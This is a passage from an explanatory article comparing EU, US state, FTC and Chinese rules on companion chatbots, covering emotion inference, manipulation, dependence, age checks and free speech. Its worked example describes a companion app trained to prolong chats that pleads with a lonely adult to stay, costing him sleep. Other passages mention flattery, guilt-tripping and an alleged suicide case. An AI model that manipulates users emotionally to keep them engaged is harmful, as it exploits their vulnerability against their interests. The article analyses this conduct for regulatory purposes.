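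Loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. The European Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness is not a "specific social or economic situation". By the same reasoning, grief probably doesn't count either. A lonely adult can still rely on the general ban on manipulation, but a violation of that ban is harder to prove. Long-term depression might qualify as a disability, so two people who use the same AI companion for the same reason could have different legal protection.

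This limit keeps the ban from covering everyone who is temporarily upset, but it also excludes many of the people most drawn to companion apps.

### Inferring emotions

The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. An employer can't justify monitoring staff as a way to detect burnout, and a medical use normally requires a certified medical device. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees'. A person may choose a language app that recognises emotions, but a school can't require pupils to use it.

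Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal. The Act classifies it as high-risk, which will bring duties such as risk management and human oversight.

A system that infers feelings only from typed text probably falls outside all these rules. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Such data can come from a trembling voice or the rhythm of someone's typing, but not from the meaning of words like "I can't stop crying". The workplace ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission applies the same definition there to keep the rules consistent.

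An employer that can't analyse its staff's voices for signs of anger may therefore be able to analyse their chat messages for the same purpose. Data protection or employment law might still prevent it, and a court could reject the Commission's interpretation.

Accuracy doesn't justify excluding text. In the Spanish robot study, text indicated people's feelings more accurately than their faces did, though mainly for happiness. A stronger reason for the exclusion is that almost any modern chatbot detects some emotion in text, so including text could make nearly all chatbots high-risk. Legislators could avoid this by covering only systems that store or act on a record of someone's emotions.

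The workplace rule covers inferring emotions, not producing them. A manager could give employees an assistant designed to make them feel guilty about leaving early without breaking this rule, as long as the assistant didn't also infer their emotions from biometric data.

### Which EU dates have moved

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, sets out the new dates.

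| Rule | Date of application | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, and inferring emotions at work or in education | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI or are exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Marking synthetic content from systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes, previously 2 August 2026 |
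| Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | Yes, previously 2 August 2026 |

A companion app that detects sadness in a user's voice already has to tell the user that it does so, but the high-risk duties won't apply for another year. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, stresses that this extension doesn't delay the transparency duties.

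Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a company to design a chatbot so that people know it is AI, unless this is already obvious. It does not require the company to disclose which emotion the chatbot is meant to produce or who profits from it. Disclosing this could still help the company legally, because the European Commission considers openness about a system's objectives a sign of lawful persuasion.

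### Twelve state laws on companion chatbots

American states mostly regulate a type of product, the companion chatbot. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws that states had passed by September 2026. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

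| State | In force | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|
| New York (2025 law) | Yes | No extra duties for minors |
| California | Yes | Covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship |
| Hawaii | Yes | No exception for business chatbots |
| Colorado | 2027 | Companies must estimate users' ages |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Bars chatbots for minors if they are foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Georgia | 2027 | Age estimates only where the risk of sexual content justifies them |
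| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Broad definitions based on simulating human conversation |
| Oregon | 2027 | Clinical best practice must guide further help for users who remain suicidal |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | No extra duties for minors |
| Washington | 2027 | Chatbots may not claim to be human to any user |

Ten of the twelve laws require extra protections for minors, generally including measures against emotional manipulation and dependence. For adults, the laws mostly require disclosure and crisis referrals. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires reminders at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, it defines a companion partly by whether the system asks unprompted questions about emotions.

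California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet someone's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and game characters that can discuss only the game. Few statutes refer directly to eliciting emotion, but SB 243 exempts a smart speaker only if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces replies likely to elicit an emotional response.

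The main duties under SB 243 are:

- **All users:** Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also publish and follow a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and referring people to crisis services.
- **Known minors:** Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the child of this and suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and sexual encouragement.
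- **Reporting:** From July 2027, companies must report each year on their crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. The final law deals mainly with users mistaking chatbots for humans, sexual content and suicide risk. A company can comply with it and still design a companion to make adults feel guilty about logging off.

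### China's rule against designing for dependence

China has gone further with its Interim Measures for human-like interactive services, which were issued on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools unless these also involve such interaction.

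Article 8 forbids excessive pandering that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages a user's real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 also regulates the company's goals for the service, which may not include replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology, or leading users into addiction or dependence.

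Article 10 could let a regulator act on evidence in a company's training reward or internal targets, without waiting for a user to become ill. It is harder to apply to a company that rewards long conversations but says it never wanted dependence. Companies must also be able to warn users about excessive dependence, and when they detect signs of such dependence, they must show a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI. Every user gets a reminder about time after two hours of continuous use.

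Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave through a button, a voice command or a typed keyword. The company may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.

The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan for serious violations and 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) if someone's life or health was harmed. For a large company, the more serious threat is an order to suspend the service. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must also submit a safety assessment, and app stores must check that developers have submitted it.

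The Measures don't treat companionship itself as harmful. Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for older people and care for children. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. It argues that American law mostly leaves users to choose their relationships and steps in at extremes such as suicide, while China tries to protect people's wider social ties. That was a fair description of the laws then in force, but New York has since adopted a much more intrusive law for minors.

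### When the user is a child

New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, according to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. Some concern suicide, sexual content or encouraging secrecy. Others are common in ordinary chatbots:

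- suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- making emotional appeals or presenting personal opinions
- flattering the user
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using personal or health information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session

The law covers generative AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, whether or not anyone markets them as companions. It exempts some tools, such as customer-service bots, if they can't discuss other subjects. It has no exemption for games, so an AI character in a horror game could break the law by telling a 15-year-old player that it is frightened.

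Legislators narrowed the New York State Senate's original bill by dropping a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me". They also broadened its restriction on flattery by removing the condition that the chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety.

A company may offer the restricted features only after it has confirmed by an approved method that the user isn't a minor, so adults who haven't had their age checked get the children's version. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

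China bars companies from offering virtual relatives or romantic partners to anyone under 18, and requires parental consent before children under 14 can use other human-like services. European regulators have used data protection law. Italy's regulator fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly because the company had no effective age checks.

### Deceptive claims and unfair pressure

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, whatever the product or the user's age. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

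Under the FTC's 1980 policy, emotional impact alone doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair, so it would be difficult to bring an unfairness case against an AI system solely over the feelings it produces. The agency would have a stronger case if the emotional pressure led to large payments or serious psychological harm.

A claim of deception is more promising. Suppose Mara's company promises that Mara will never make users feel guilty about leaving, but Mara regularly does. The FTC could treat the promise as a false claim about the product. Regulators could therefore enforce a company's voluntary statement of the emotion its product targets, though this might deter cautious companies from making one.

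In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from engagement. The orders seek information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. A federal law also requires companies to offer a simple way to cancel online subscriptions, which could matter if a companion chatbot kept users from reaching the cancellation page.

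European consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because it doesn't require significant harm. A regulator has to show that an unfair practice is likely to affect an average consumer's commercial decision. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission counted continuing to use a service as such a decision, so the law might cover pressure to stay in a conversation even if the user pays nothing extra.

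### A companion that pleads with an adult

A man in his forties types "goodnight" to his companion app. It replies that it will be lonely and begs him to stay. He usually stays for ten minutes, and after several months he is sleeping badly. The company trained the model to prolong conversations but never told it to plead. The app clearly identifies itself as AI and has a good procedure for responding to suicidal users.

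| Law | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Probably legal | Lost sleep may not be significant harm |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Doesn't apply | Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability |
| EU consumer law | Possibly illegal | Pressure may affect his decision to keep using the service |
| FTC Act | Probably legal | He can close the app, and the injury is limited |
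| California's SB 243 | Legal | It has no rule against pleading with adults |
| New York's 2025 law | Legal | It requires reminders, but doesn't ban pleading |
| New York's S9051B, from January 2027 | Illegal until the company checks his age | The plea is an emotional appeal |
| China's Measures | Probably illegal | The reply obstructs his exit |

These are predictions, since no court or regulator seems to have decided such a case. The EU result could easily change if the man became seriously depressed or stopped seeing his friends. Lack of intent wouldn't protect the company, but the regulator would still have to link his condition to the app. *Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* argues that companion AI needs its own theory of harm that accounts for how companies make money from intimacy. Such a theory might recognise a gradual loss of friendships as a harm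 before it leads to illness.

New York's result is odd, because the man loses his protection by proving that he is an adult. That makes sense if the purpose is to protect children, but adults can feel pressured too.

The promise of "one more thing" might not count as an emotional appeal in New York, because it works through curiosity. This tactic, the most effective in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, could therefore remain legal to use even on children, unless the attorney general adds it to the list. China's Article 19 would cover both this tactic and emotional appeals, because it regulates what happens when someone tries to leave.

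### Do these laws go too far?

Critics of the New York law say it restricts useful and harmless behaviour. Brinsa reports two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" might be encouraging them or breaking the rule against flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a chocolate bar the next, the law might stop the chatbot from using the earlier information to warn them. Companies may also be liable for a single unexpected reply, since the law doesn't require a pattern.

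Supporters think the danger to children justifies strict rules. Adam Raine's parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, cited that death when he defended the bill against opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, says more than 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed it.

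Their concern is reasonable, but it doesn't address the allergy example. Legislators could allow chatbots to remember information needed for a child's safety, but not to use what the child confided in the past to deepen an attachment. Brinsa points out that California's newer law, SB 1119, requires companies to take "reasonable measures" and undergo independent audits. This standard is more lenient toward companies that make honest mistakes, but it protects children less reliably.

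The scope of China's Measures has also drawn criticism. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questioned whether the December 2025 draft would cover only companions or almost all chatbots. The final version's exemptions help, but *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) still finds the definitions imprecise. It recommends including mental state among the criteria for identifying vulnerable users, which would help the lonely adults whom age-based protection misses.

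### Age checks and privacy

An age check can require adults to hand over sensitive information before they discuss something private. New York tries to limit this by requiring companies to offer more than one method, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. In most cases, companies must also delete the information immediately. Still, people who distrust the check may prefer the restricted version, and a child could use a parent's account.

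China's approach intrudes further on privacy. Users must register and give information such as their age and an emergency contact. The company must watch for extreme distress and notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life is clearly in danger. That could save a suicidal user. But a teenager may stop confiding in the chatbot if they are afraid of their parents and know the company might contact them.

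### Free speech

Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's vague wording raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Supreme Court has given both sides some support. In 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

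New York's rule against chatbots expressing personal opinions to minors looks particularly hard to defend, because it could cover an opinion about a novel. A rule against chatbots falsely claiming to be human is much easier to defend. China's Measures raise a more serious problem, which is that a government can control what people read by using its power to protect their feelings. The same article that bans inducing dependence also bans content that violates "core socialist values".

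### Who might lose support

New York's restrictions could make a chatbot less helpful to someone who has nobody else to talk to. Suppose a 16-year-old says on Monday that she has been thinking about hurting herself. On Tuesday, the chatbot may not be able to use that information or ask how she is feeling unless she raises the subject again, whereas a human counsellor would certainly ask. Oregon, by contrast, will require additional help for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot refers them to a crisis service.

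Supporters can reply that a general chatbot is a poor substitute for a counsellor, and that there is only weak evidence that its warmth has lasting benefits. This is a good argument against letting a chatbot act as a child's best friend, but not against letting it briefly ask whether she is safe.

A ban on pressuring people when they try to leave would avoid most of these objections. It could protect adults as well as children without an age check, and companies could still build systems that offer sympathy and remember a user's allergies. It would need an exception for users at immediate risk of suicide.
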